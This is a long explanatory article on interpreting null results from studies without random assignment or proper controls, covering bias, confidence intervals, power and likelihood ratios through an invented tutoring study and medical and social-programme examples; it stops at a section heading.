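# How to interpret null results from studies without random assignment or proper controls

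## What a null result is and what a sound comparison needs

A null result is a finding in which researchers cannot tell the estimated effect of a treatment apart from zero. The treatment may be a drug, a teaching method, a change in the law or access to a piece of software. People drop programmes, clear products and release AI systems because of null results. But while a treatment that does nothing will usually produce a null result, so will an effective treatment in a study that had little chance of finding the effect, and the two reports can look the same. This ambiguity is worst in weakly designed studies, where something other than chance decided who got the treatment, the control group was missing or also got the treatment, or the sample left out the relevant people.

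### An invented study

Suppose a school district offers free after-school maths tutoring to eleven-year-olds, and a hundred sign up. At the end of the year, a researcher compares their scores on a 100-point test with those of a hundred classmates who did not sign up. The tutored pupils average 61 and the others 60, and the researcher reports that tutoring had no effect.

EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, defines an effect as the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Here it is the difference between a pupil's score with tutoring and the score the same pupil would have had without it. Nobody can observe both scores, so researchers use the results of a control group, people who go without the treatment, in place of the missing score. Most of what can go wrong in a study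 like this one comes from using one group's results in place of another's.

Chance affects even a fair comparison. A different two hundred pupils from the same schools would have given a somewhat different gap between the groups. The standard error measures how far the estimate typically strays for this reason. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, meaning that roughly two thirds of pupils land within 15 points of the average. The standard error is then about 2.1 points (15 × √(1/100 + 1/100)). The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the one-point estimate, from −3.2 to 5.2 points. This is the range of effects compatible with the data, allowing for chance error. If chance were the only source of error, intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect in about 95 studies out of 100.

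A significance test assumes that the true effect is zero. The p-value is the probability, on that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and *Replication of null results* describes a null result as typically one above that threshold. The tutoring study's p-value is 0.64, which means only that a one-point gap would be unsurprising if tutoring had no effect. The same gap would be just as unsurprising if tutoring added two points, because one is as far from two as it is from zero.

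Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. In a fair comparison with a hundred pupils in each group, the power is about 80% for an effect of six points and only about 30% for an effect of three. Researchers usually regard 80% as respectable, but *Replication of null results* points out that it still means a null result one time in five when the effect is real. With 30% power, a null result occurs seven times in ten when the effect is real.

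### Effect, bias and chance

Everything said so far assumed a fair comparison. The general case is an identity:

estimate = true effect + bias + chance error

Deaton and Cartwright (2016), in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials*, show where the error comes from. In their model, each person's outcome is the sum of the treatment's effect on that person, if treated, and the effects of every other cause, known or unknown. For a maths score, the other causes might be last year's maths, sleep, or a parent who helps with homework. The difference between the treated and control groups' average outcomes is therefore the average effect among the treated plus the net difference between the groups in the other causes, which they write as S₁ − S₀.

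That net difference has two parts, bias and chance error. If the researcher ran the same study many times, recruiting pupils in the same way each time, the average of S₁ − S₀ would be the bias. The chance error is the amount by which S₁ − S₀ in the actual run differs from that average.

Suppose we knew the figures that no real researcher could see. Tutoring raises scores by six points. The pupils who signed up were mostly struggling, and without tutoring they would have averaged six points less than their classmates. Luck added one point. The estimate is 6 − 6 + 1 = 1.

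The confidence interval of −3.2 to 5.2 does not contain the true effect. Its formula uses the spread of the scores and the number of pupils, neither of which reflects why the pupils signed up. Cochrane's *Background to risk of bias assessment in randomized trials* (2019), training material from the organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, makes the same distinction between random error, which the interval reflects, and bias, which may push an estimate up or down and which reviewers cannot measure directly. Bias also makes the power figure misleading. The study was calculated to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point effect, but because the bias cancels the effect, results from repeats of the study would scatter around zero, and only about one in twenty would reach significance.

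Random assignment removes the bias. Suppose two hundred pupils want tutoring and a lottery gives it to half of them. A struggling pupil is then equally likely to be in either group, and the same is true of pupils with any other characteristic, including those nobody recorded. The expected value of S₁ − S₀ is therefore zero.

A single random assignment can give an estimate far from the true effect. *Randomized Experiments*, an online teaching chapter, illustrates this with a small population in which the true average effect is 2.17. Three random assignments of the same people give estimates of 3.67, 0 and 0.67, and the zero is due to chance alone. Deaton and Cartwright stress that randomization does not limit the size of the imbalance between groups in one trial. It does provide a sound basis for calculating how large such imbalances tend to be, and the result of that calculation is the standard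 error.

A larger sample reduces the chance error but not the bias. With 10,000 pupils in each group, the standard error of the tutoring study would fall to about 0.2 points. If those pupils had still volunteered for the same reasons, the estimate would be close to zero, with an interval of less than half a point on either side, and the district would have a precise but wrong answer. Imai, King and Stuart (2008) explain in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference* that, in non-randomized studies generally, error from unmeasured differences between the groups does not go away on average or as the sample grows.

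### Three defects

Non-random assignment affects the bias term when people choose the treatment themselves, or a doctor or teacher chooses it for them, for reasons that also affect the outcome. The standard name for this is confounding, which means that a person's group and outcome share causes (Reeves, Deeks and colleagues, 2024, *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers). Researchers can remove some of the bias by comparing pupils who had the same maths score the year before, but they can't do this for motivation or trouble at home if they have no record of it. The rating system for medical evidence described in *Core GRADE 4* (2025) accordingly starts randomized trials at high certainty and non-randomized studies at low.

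A contaminated control group can also add to the bias term, even after a perfect lottery. Suppose a third of the pupils who lose the draw have private tutors who are just as good. The control average rises by two points, and the expected estimate falls from six to four. EGAP's *10 Things Your Null Result Might Mean* gives a similar case, in which a new counselling scheme fails to raise school attendance because the schools already provided some counselling. That null result means the scheme added nothing detectable to existing services, but it leaves open whether counselling works at all. When there is no control group, the researcher has to use something like the pupils' own scores from the year before, and the bias then includes the effects of everything else that changed over the year, such as a harder test or a new teacher.

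An unrepresentative sample is a different kind of fault, because bias and chance error can both be zero and the number still mislead. What changes is the meaning of "true effect". It now refers to the people in the study, and a reader who cares about some wider population needs a longer identity:

estimate = effect in the population + (effect in the sample − effect in the population) + bias + chance error

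The error formula in *Is it who you are or where you are* (2021), a paper on why effects differ between sites, has the same parts: imbalance between the groups, a mismatch between the study's participants and the target population, and noise. *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (Barnard, Huling and Wolfson, 2024) calls the mismatch "estimand mismatch", an estimand being the quantity a study sets out to estimate. If the treatment has the same effect on everyone, the mismatch term is zero. Otherwise the study can correctly estimate the effect for its participants and still be wrong about the target population.

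The best-known illustration is a satirical but real randomized trial, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues, 2018). It found no deaths or major injuries among people who jumped with a parachute or among those who jumped without one. The participants jumped from stationary aircraft at an average height of 0.6 metres, while the passengers whom the researchers screened but did not enrol were at an average of 9,146 metres, travelling at 800 kilometres an hour. The finding is correct for a jump of 0.6 metres, but it doesn't show that parachutes make no difference at cruising altitude.

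Serious studies often avoid one defect but have another. Imai and colleagues compare two studies of whether women with breast cancer live as long after breast conservation (removal of the tumour plus radiation) as after mastectomy. One was a trial that randomly assigned 237 women, all of whom had agreed to take part and could travel to the US National Institutes of Health for follow-up visits. The other, by the US General Accounting Office, used records on 5,000 patients whose treatment had been chosen by the women and their doctors. The records came from a database that covered nearly all women with a diagnosis in five states and four metropolitan areas. Several randomized trials had indicated similar survival, and the General Accounting Office found that the result held in the broader population. The small trial's participants may have been unusual, and the treatment groups in the large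 study may have differed from the start. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either finding alone, because two different biases would have to produce the same error by coincidence.

### Three claims that sound alike

The tutoring researcher wrote that tutoring "had no effect". There are three things this could mean, and they need very different support.

"We did not detect an effect" is a claim about the study. It is true of the tutoring study and would be true no matter how badly the study was designed.

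"There is no effect" is an extremely exact claim about the world. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, explains that a high p-value cannot establish this claim because the p-value is calculated by assuming there is no effect, so it cannot also be evidence for that assumption. OnlineStatBook's *Interpreting Non-Significant Results* gives the example of James Bond, who has a 51% probability of correctly judging whether a martini was shaken or stirred, which is very slightly better than chance. An experimenter tests him 100 times and he gets 49 right. The p-value is 0.62, which provides no evidence of his ability even though he has it. The experimenter would need to test him more than 15,000 times to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

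Data can support the claim that any effect is too small to matter, provided someone has decided how large an effect would matter. In another OnlineStatBook example, people who take an insomnia treatment fall asleep two minutes sooner on average, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8 minutes. The researcher may conclude that the benefit is eight minutes or less, but the patient has to decide whether eight minutes is worth having.

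The same reasoning can mislead the district in the tutoring study because the estimate is biased. The top of the interval is 5.2 points, but the true effect is six. If the district thinks tutoring is worth its cost at three points, the study is inconclusive. If it requires eight points, it can drop the programme, and it happens to be right. If it requires 5.5, the interval still rules out a worthwhile effect, and the district drops a programme that meets its requirement. The calculation is the same in each case, and the district can't tell from the data whether bias has led it to the wrong decision.

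Researchers often confuse these claims. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as the absence of an effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. The coding was strict, and some readers will find it harsh to count a phrase such as "the groups were similar" as an error. Three earlier counts of this error, from fewer psychology journals, ranged from 38% to 72%. It may be more telling that none of the 599 articles specified the smallest effect the researchers would have cared about, which they needed to do to support the third claim.

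*Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, a paper on psychological statistics, argues that researchers count some null results against a theory and ignore others without a coherent reason for the choice. Three general views could give them a reason when the size of the bias is unknown. The first is that a null result from a weak design is worthless, because the bias could have hidden an effect of any size. The second is that it is evidence in proportion to its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if there is no effect than if there is an effect of a stated size. The third is that it counts only against the effects it excludes after allowing for both bias and chance. On this view, a null result supports the conclusion that an effect is too small to matter only if it excludes everything beyond an equivalence margin, which is the largest effect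 still too small to matter, and only if the researchers set that margin before they saw the data.

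## The view that a null result from a weak design tells us nothing

The usual slogan for this view is the title of a short note by two medical statisticians, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995). They objected to doctors calling a randomized trial "negative" just because the difference between two treatments was not statistically significant.

Their complaint was that many trials were too small. In one trial, doctors compared two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins, the drug octreotide and a procedure called sclerotherapy. They had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they recruited 100. If the difference they cared about existed, the trial had a 5% chance of reaching significance, which is also roughly the chance when two treatments work equally well. Non-significance alone therefore could not help show whether that difference existed.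 The doctors concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart. Such trials were common. Of 71 trials with non-significant results from one leading journal in 1978–79, only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

The remedy for a small randomized trial is more patients. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five of which had reached statistical significance. Reviewers who combined the trials found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Chance had made some of the estimates too high and others too low, and combining them largely cancelled those errors.

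None of this is about biased studies. Altman and Bland end by recommending case-control studies as a source of evidence against a suspected danger. In these studies, researchers compare the past exposures of people with and without a disease, and nobody assigns the exposures at random. So although Altman and Bland's title supplies the slogan, they did not think that a null result from a non-randomized study was worthless, and anyone who does needs a different argument.

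### An equal and opposite bias

If a study is so large that chance error is negligible, and its estimate is zero, the true effect and the bias must add up to zero. Both could be zero. The treatment could also raise scores by 0.10 standard deviations while the bias lowers the estimate by 0.10, or the figures could be 0.50 and −0.50, or the treatment could do harm that the bias hides. All these combinations lead to the same data, so no analysis of the data can favour one over another. A null result therefore excludes no effect size unless the researcher assumes something about the bias, and that assumption has to come from outside the study. For example, ruling out an effect of 0.50 requires assuming that the bias is not −0.50.

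This argument is stronger than the one about small trials because extra participants make the problem worse. A bias of −0.10 standard deviations, for instance, would cancel out a true effect of 0.10 (1.5 points on the maths test in the tutoring example).

| People in the study (two equal groups) | Typical 95% interval | Repeats of the study in which the interval contains the true effect |
|---|---|---|
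| 100 | −0.39 to 0.39 | 92% |
| 1,000 | −0.12 to 0.12 | 65% |
| 10,000 | −0.04 to 0.04 | about 0.1% |

At each of these sizes, about 95% of repeats of the study would give a null result. The interval from 100 people usually contains the true effect, but only because it is wide enough to contain almost any plausible effect. Someone who had learned from Altman and Bland to distrust small null results and trust large ones would wrongly be most confident in the study of 10,000.

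Collecting more studies of the same kind doesn't help either, unless their biases cancel. In *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026) model one experiment alongside many observational studies, which don't assign treatment at random. If the biases of the observational studies average zero, a large enough collection of them reveals the true effect. If nobody knows the average bias, the collection adds nothing to the estimate from the experiment, because the average of even a thousand such studies is the true effect plus the average bias, and the studies give no way to separate the two. When Wu and colleagues applied a standard method that estimates the average bias from the same studies, the stated uncertainty about the effect shrank as studies accumulated, although the estimate was no better than before.

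The underlying theorem comes from Gerber, Green and Kaplan (2009), in *The illusion of learning from observational research*. The political scientist Christopher Achen, in *RCTs versus Observational Research*, sets it out for a researcher who has one experiment and one observational study and wants to average them sensibly. The share of the weight that the observational study should receive is

weight = E / (E + O + B)

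where E is the squared standard error of the experiment, O is the squared standard error of the observational study, and B is the variance of the researcher's beliefs about the bias, in other words how unsure she is about it. (The formula assumes that she has no prior opinion about the effect itself and has already subtracted any bias she expects.)

Suppose the experiment has 100 participants and the observational study has 10,000. If the researcher is certain that there is no bias, the observational study should receive 99% of the weight. If her uncertainty about the bias has a standard deviation of 0.5, the share falls to 14%, and it would still be 14% if the observational study had ten million participants. As her uncertainty grows without limit, the share falls to zero, and at that limit a null result from ten million people should not change her mind at all. Gerber and colleagues argued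 that under conditions like these, funders should spend little or nothing on observational research.

### Misreading in both directions

A more practical reason to ignore null results from weak designs is that people read too much into null results even from good ones. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals found that misinterpretation of non-statistically significant*, examined the abstracts of 50 randomized trials with non-significant results in four leading medical journals. The researchers concluded in 28 abstracts that the treatments did not differ, stressed only the lack of significance in another 19, and called the finding inconclusive in just one.

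Hemming and colleagues give the example of ORBITA, a 230-patient trial of a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries. The trial's researchers wrote that the procedure did not increase exercise time more than a placebo did. They were looking for an improvement of 30 seconds, and the confidence interval ran from −8.9 to 42.0 seconds, so the trial had not ruled out an improvement of that size.

Some conclusions of "no difference" may well be right. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* reexamined 43 null results that one of the same journals published in 2015. It found that the evidence for no effect was strong on average, though it varied widely and tended to be stronger in larger samples.

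The wording of a finding matters more once other papers cite it. Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026) covers a paper whose authors estimate that about half of research papers and conference presentations contain the misreading. One reader called this a puritan complaint about phrasing, since scientists are trained to interpret the statistics themselves. Jakub Tomek, a co-author of the paper, replied that readers can check a claim of "no difference" fairly easily where it first appears, but that other papers then cite the claim, and others cite those. If the design is weak, even readers who check the original paper can miss the bias.

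Researchers also make the opposite mistake of explaining away null results. In *Listen to the data when results are not significant* (*BMJ*, 2008), Hewitt, Mitchell and Torgerson looked at how trialists interpret their own non-significant findings, and found that some kept supporting an intervention despite evidence that it might be harmful. Hewitt and colleagues describe the kinds of excuse to look out for: the study lacked power, the result was of "borderline significance", or the sample was too modest for firm conclusions. Any of these can be true, but it is a problem if researchers raise them only when the result disappoints them.

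Figures from heart medicine suggest that some nonsignificant results leave room for a meaningful benefit and others do not. *Are potentially clinically meaningful benefits misinterpreted in cardiovascular randomized trials?* reports 18 trials in which researchers declared the new treatment superior without a statistically significant result. In 12 of those, both the estimate and the favourable end of the interval were consistent with a benefit large enough to matter, so the researchers had some reason to hope the treatment worked, but not to call it superior. In two others, neither the estimate nor the favourable end of the interval was consistent with such a benefit.

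Ignoring all null results from weak designs would stop a school district from dropping a good tutoring programme because of a biased comparison, but it would also let supporters of a useless programme dismiss every such result. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* notes that if there really is no effect, researchers may waste time and money continuing to search for one.

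### How often does nobody know anything about the bias?

The cancellation argument and the theorem are both valid, but the premise that researchers know nothing about the bias is open to doubt. Taken literally, it means that they consider a bias of five standard deviations as plausible as one of 0.05. On the maths test in the tutoring example, five standard deviations is 75 points. The pupils who did not sign up averaged 60, so a bias of −75 would mean that the volunteers would have averaged −15 without tutoring, on a test where the lowest mark is zero. Researchers therefore cannot be completely ignorant of the bias in this example, and the previous year's marks would narrow the range much further.

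Researchers also have some evidence about how large biases tend to be, though far from enough to know the bias in any particular study. Many have compared observational studies with experiments on the same questions. Wu and colleagues recount that some found that well-designed observational studies came close to the experimental results, while others found substantial discrepancies.

Wu and colleagues propose the more direct method of running the same kind of study on something known to have no effect. Apart from chance error, any effect this "calibration study" finds is bias. For the tutoring study, a researcher could compare the two groups' marks from before the tutoring, which the tutoring cannot have changed. With enough calibration studies, researchers can estimate the average bias and how much it varies, and observational studies can then improve the estimate of the effect. If the calibration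 studies come out at −0.10 on average, an estimate of zero in the real study is evidence that the treatment works, with a best guess of 0.10. The method depends on the calibration studies and the real ones having the same general kind of bias, which researchers have to argue for case by case.

Partial knowledge of the bias makes a null result more informative about large effects than about small ones. Suppose a researcher has good reason to think that the bias is unlikely to exceed 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. A null result from 10,000 people is then strong evidence against an effect of 0.5 but hardly any evidence against an effect of 0.1. The view that the null result tells us nothing is therefore close to the truth for a cheap programme that would pay for itself at 0.1, but badly wrong for an expensive one that needs 0.5.

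The view is also hard to hold consistently. The cancellation argument applies to any estimate, not only to zero. An estimate of 0.30 fits a useless treatment and a bias of 0.30 just as well as it fits an effective treatment and no bias, so someone who knows nothing about the bias has to ignore positive results from the same designs too. Gerber and colleagues accept this, since their theorem gives an observational study no weight, regardless of its result. Few researchers are so strict in practice. In *experimental reasoning in social science* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman endorses randomized experiments as the gold standard but says that almost none of his own applied papers used experimental data.

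For many years, non-randomized studies led doctors to believe that hormone replacement therapy protected women against heart disease, but large randomized trials later did not support that belief. A doctor who accepted those studies but would have dismissed a null result from the same design was treating the two findings differently without an obvious reason. Treating them differently can be justified if the people who receive a treatment are worse off to begin with, as critics of an early evaluation of the American preschool programme Head Start argued, because a null result then deserves more suspicion than a positive one. But a critic who argues this way claims to know the direction of the bias, and so gives up the premise that made the null result worthless. Without such a claim, anyone who would have counted a positive result in a treatment's favour has to count a null result at least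 slightly against it.

Achen takes the demand for consistency further, arguing that experiments have an unknown bias of their own when people apply the results elsewhere. For example, the result of a field experiment on voter turnout in a Michigan Republican primary could be far from the truth for Democrats in a Louisiana general election. Achen adds a term for this error to the formula and lets the uncertainty about it grow without limit, while assuming that the observational study has no bias. The experiment then receives no weight. He calls this result an "Illusion of Experimental Learning Theorem" and considers it just as misleading as the original theorem.

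His reply works only for readers who want to generalise. For the people who took part in an experiment, random assignment removes the bias without any assumption about its size, and no observational study can offer that. But most readers of a trial do want to apply it to someone else, which they do by judging how different the new setting is likely to be. They can judge confounding in the same way. Achen asks critics of observational work for plausible counterarguments and not "just any speculative counterargument". For a null result, that means naming a cause that would push the estimate in the right direction and by roughly enough to hide a worthwhile effect. A critic of the tutoring study can easily do this, because struggling pupils are more likely to sign up and a six-point gap between them and their classmates is less than half a standard deviation. To hide a 30-point effect in the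 same way, the volunteers would need to have started two standard deviations behind, a gap their teachers would have noticed.

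## The view that it is evidence, in proportion to how probable it was

A critic who names a plausible bias has shown that a null result is weaker evidence than it looks, but not how much weaker. The likelihood ratio can measure the strength of the evidence. If the result is ten times more probable with no effect than with an effect of some stated size, it favours no effect by ten to one. If it is equally probable either way, it favours neither.

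### Why a null result has to count

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, gives an example from February 1942 in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007). Weeks before the US government began interning Japanese-Americans, the Californian politician Earl Warren was testifying at a congressional hearing when a questioner pointed out that Japanese-Americans had committed no sabotage so far. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because he took it to mean that saboteurs were holding back for one coordinated attack.

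Actual sabotage would hardly have reassured him, which makes his position inconsistent. To see why, write H for a claim, such as "tutoring works", and E for a positive result. Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

A researcher's confidence before a study is therefore a weighted average of her confidence after a positive result and her confidence after any other result. If a positive result would raise her confidence, the other possible results, taken together, must lower it.

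A null result can lower confidence in an effect only slightly. Suppose a researcher thinks tutoring is equally likely to add three points or do nothing, and her study has 30% power. A significant result has a 30% chance if tutoring works and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so it would raise her confidence that tutoring works from 50% to 86%. A null result has a 70% chance if tutoring works and a 95% chance if it doesn't, so it would lower her confidence only to 42%. The rise is larger but less likely than the fall, and on average they cancel out. With 80% power, a null result would lower her confidence to 17%.

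The philosopher Elliott Sober makes the same argument about fossils, and Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, sets it out before questioning it. An expedition digs for the remains of an animal intermediate between two living species. Finding one would favour the hypothesis that the species share an ancestor, because such a find is more probable if they do. On either hypothesis, the probabilities of finding and not finding a fossil sum to one, so not finding one must be more probable if they don't share an ancestor. Sober concludes that the statisticians' slogan is literally false but that, read charitably, it means that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. The argument applies to expeditions that dug as planned and found nothing, not to those that never reached the site.

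The blog post *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* gives a real example of a small update. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had put the chance that a new Covid variant was less lethal at 72%. A study then failed to reject the null hypothesis, which a newspaper reported as "no evidence", and the forecast fell to 63%. It soon recovered and reached 80%. Assuming the study alone caused the drop, the forecasters treated the null result as about 1.5 times more probable if the variant was no less lethal.

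Warren has a partial defence, which matters for biased studies. Suppose he had thought three possibilities equally likely: a disciplined network of saboteurs, an undisciplined one, and none. Suppose he had also expected only an undisciplined network to commit small acts of sabotage early on. A few months without sabotage would then have ruled out the undisciplined network and raised the probability of the disciplined one from a third to a half. The probability that there was any network at all would still have fallen, from two thirds to a half. So a lack of evidence can make one version of a claim more probable, as long as it lowers the probability of the other versions by more.

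### The ratio for an estimate of zero

Harms and Lakens (2018) explain in *Making 'null effects' informative* that researchers can judge "no effect" only against a stated alternative. They add that in most studies without random assignment, the true difference is arguably never exactly zero. When people choose their own groups, the groups will differ a little even if the treatment is useless. For a weak design, calculating the probability of a null result therefore requires a term for bias as well as an effect size.

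Here d is the effect size and s is the standard error. The researcher also writes down m, her best guess at the bias, and s_b, the standard deviation that expresses her uncertainty about that guess. A positive m means the comparison makes the treatment look better than it is. If the treatment does nothing, she expects an estimate of m, and if it works, she expects d + m. Either way, the estimate may differ from what she expects because of chance or because she has misjudged the bias. These two errors are independent, so their total variance, V, is s² + s_b².

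If both errors follow the usual bell curve, the probability of an estimate (strictly, its probability density) is proportional to exp(−distance² / 2V), where the distance is between the estimate and its expected value. An estimate of exactly zero is a distance of m from what she expects if there is no effect and d + m from what she expects if there is one. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

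ratio in favour of no effect = exp(−m² / 2V) ÷ exp(−(d + m)² / 2V) = exp((d² + 2dm) / (2(s² + s_b²)))

The table applies this to an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is three points on the maths test in the tutoring example. The standard error is 0.05, which requires about 800 pupils in each group. The last column is for a researcher who at first thinks "no effect" and "an effect of 0.2" are equally likely and considers no other possibilities.

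| Expected bias (m) | Uncertainty about the bias (s_b) | Ratio in favour of no effect | Probability of no effect, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 62% |
| +0.1 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 72% |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50% |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 38% |

In the top row, the researcher is certain there is no bias. If tutoring worked, an estimate of zero would be four standard errors too low. That almost never happens by chance, so the result is close to conclusive.

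In the next row, she doesn't know the direction of the bias, but thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that it is smaller than 0.2 in either direction. A bias of −0.2 would then not be unusual, so an effective programme could easily produce an estimate of zero, and the ratio falls from 2,981 to 1.6. Even with an infinite number of pupils, the ratio would be only 1.65.

Now suppose she expects the comparison to favour tutoring by 0.1 even if tutoring is useless, perhaps because keen pupils signed up. She should then expect an estimate of about 0.1 if tutoring is useless and about 0.3 if it works. The actual estimate was below both but closer to 0.1, so the null result is stronger evidence that tutoring is useless, with a likelihood ratio of 2.6.

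If she expects a bias of 0.1 against tutoring, useless tutoring should produce a result of −0.1 and effective tutoring +0.1. A result of zero is halfway between the two, so it favours neither. This happens whenever the expected bias is minus half the effect, however sure she is of that bias.

In the bottom row, she expects the pupils who signed up to have been 0.2 behind their classmates. If tutoring did nothing, they should still be 0.2 behind. If it closed the gap, she would expect an estimate of zero, so the null result favours an effect by 1.6 to one. Like Warren's partial defence, this is consistent, provided she accepts that an estimate below −0.1 would have to count against tutoring.

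For an estimate other than zero, the same formula works with m minus the estimate in place of m. The original tutoring study had an estimate of one point and a standard error of 2.1. With no bias, this result favours no effect over a six-point effect by about 14 to one. But for a teacher who expected the volunteers to start six points behind, with a standard deviation of three points, it favours the six-point effect by about six to one.

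The view that a null result from a weak design provides no evidence is a special case of the formula. As uncertainty about the bias grows without limit, every ratio in the table approaches one.

### Null results from designs that favour an effect

A null result is stronger evidence of no effect when the researcher expects the bias to favour the treatment. The classic reason to expect this comes from Peter Rossi, a sociologist who spent decades evaluating American social programmes. Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, summed up the field's findings in a series of "laws". His Iron Law is that the expected value of any net impact assessment of a large-scale social programme is zero. His Stainless Steel Law is that the better designed the assessment, the more likely it is to find zero.

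Rossi attributes the second law to selection. When a programme appears to work, the most likely alternative explanation is that it attracted people who would have improved anyway, or that its administrators picked clients who were already recovering. Random assignment removes that advantage, and the apparent success often disappears.

Rossi did not discuss null results from weak designs, but the implication for them follows fairly directly. If people who join a job-training scheme tend to be more motivated than those who don't, they should earn more afterwards even if the training is useless. If they earn no more, the design is unlikely to have hidden a benefit. How much this strengthens the evidence from a null result depends on how precisely researchers know the bias. In the table, expecting a bias of +0.1 instead of zero raises the ratio only from 1.6 to 2.6, because the uncertainty of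 0.2 is twice as large as the bias. With half that uncertainty, the ratio rises from 5 to about 25.

The laws are a weak basis for assuming that the bias is positive in any particular case. Rossi called them statistical tendencies and listed exceptions to the Iron Law, including old-age pensions, Medicare and federally subsidised family planning clinics. Besharov (2024), in *Program Evaluation’s Path to Greater Policy Relevance*, describes them as an informal and humorous overstatement. Selection can also bias the results against a programme, as critics of the early evaluation of Head Start argued. Rossi noted that Head Start was beginning to show benefits after many years of equivocal findings. Anyone using his argument has to say who signs up for the programme and why.

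Some of the zeros behind the Iron Law may also be small effects that researchers missed. Rossi thought that people overestimate what even the best programmes can achieve, and so design evaluations with too little power to detect the small effects that programmes are likely to have. Under the formula, a null result is weak evidence against a small effect. For an effect of 0.1, the ratio in the table's second row would be only 1.1.

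He also gives cases in which the null result was probably correct but provided little evidence about the idea behind the programme. In Houston, police officers telephoned victims of crime to ask how they were doing and offer help. They reached about 230 people in a year and could do little except refer them to other agencies. The victims they called rated the police no differently from randomly selected victims who got no call. Rossi suspected that the calls would have worked if the officers had been able to offer substantial help. The null result is evidence that these calls had no effect, but much weaker evidence that a better-resourced programme would have none.

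### Likelihood ratios in published research

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, calculated likelihood ratios for 169 non-significant results from 130 randomized trials that six leading medical journals published in 2021. For each result, they compared "no effect" with the effect that the trial's researchers had assumed when they worked out how many patients they needed.

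The ratio favoured no effect in 91% of the results. In 69% it was above 10, which some guidelines treat as strong evidence, and in 52% it was above 100. But in 9% the data favoured the treatment. The most extreme of these results came from a trial of surgery on fetuses with a hole in the diaphragm. Babies in the surgery group were 1.27 times as likely to survive to leave intensive care, which fell just short of significance. The researchers had hoped for 1.36. The result was much closer to that than to no effect, so the ratio was five to one in favour of surgery.

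The P value was a poor guide to these ratios, with a rank correlation of only 0.16, partly because the ratio depends on how large an effect the researchers hoped to find. In a colon cancer trial, the rate of recurrence or death was 11% lower with the drug celecoxib, and in a heart failure trial, the rate of bad outcomes was 12% lower with closer monitoring, with a similar confidence interval. The cancer researchers had hoped for a 21% reduction, and their result favoured neither hypothesis, while the heart researchers had hoped for 30%, and theirs favoured no effect by almost ten to one.

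Because of this, the method can easily give misleading results. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron point out that researchers may exaggerate the effect they expect so that a trial they can afford looks large enough. A moderately good result then appears to be strong evidence that the treatment does nothing. They suggest that readers who doubt the stated effect recalculate the ratio with an effect they choose themselves, and that everyone also look at the whole confidence interval, since the true effect may match neither hypothesis.

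All of these trials used random assignment, so the calculation has no term for bias. Adding one shows how much the ratios depend on random assignment. If a reader doesn't know the direction of the bias and her uncertainty about its size equals the standard error, each ratio shrinks to its square root, so 100 becomes 10. About half of the 169 results would still have ratios above 10. If her uncertainty is twice the standard error, each ratio shrinks to its fifth root, so 100 becomes 2.5, and fewer than one in five would exceed 10. The ratios of large studies shrink most, because their standard errors are small compared with any realistic uncertainty about bias.

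A newer study seems to contradict these findings. *Evaluating evidential strength of statistically nonsignificant meta-analyses with likelihood ratios* (Sharifan, Harrod and colleagues, 2026) examined 936 non-significant meta-analyses, of two or more studies each, from Cochrane reviews published in 2025. In the main analysis, 74% gave weak evidence for an effect, 26% were inconclusive, and none favoured the absence of an effect.

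Two of their choices explain most of the difference. First, they compared "no effect" with the effect that each meta-analysis had observed. No hypothesis can fit an estimate better than the estimate itself, so this comparison could never have favoured no effect. Second, they included only P values between 0.05 and 0.20. For every P value in that range, the standard formula gives a ratio between about 2.3 and 6.8 to one in favour of the observed effect, whatever the treatments were. The range would also have left out most of the null results in the trials that Perneger and Gayet-Ageron studied, where about three quarters of the P values were above 0.19.

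In a more useful secondary analysis, Sharifan and colleagues compared "no effect" with predefined small, medium and large effects in 732 of the meta-analyses. The results favoured no effect over a small effect in 20% of them, over a medium effect in 55% and over a large effect in 75%. The restriction on P values limited the analysis to borderline results, so these percentages probably understate how often null results in general favour no effect.

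Halsey recommends likelihood ratios, and the closely related Bayes factor, to biologists who want to test for the absence of any effect. According to *Replication of null results*, these measures are attractive because, unlike a P value, they distinguish evidence of absence (a value well above one) from absence of evidence (a value near one).

### The objection that the bias is a guess

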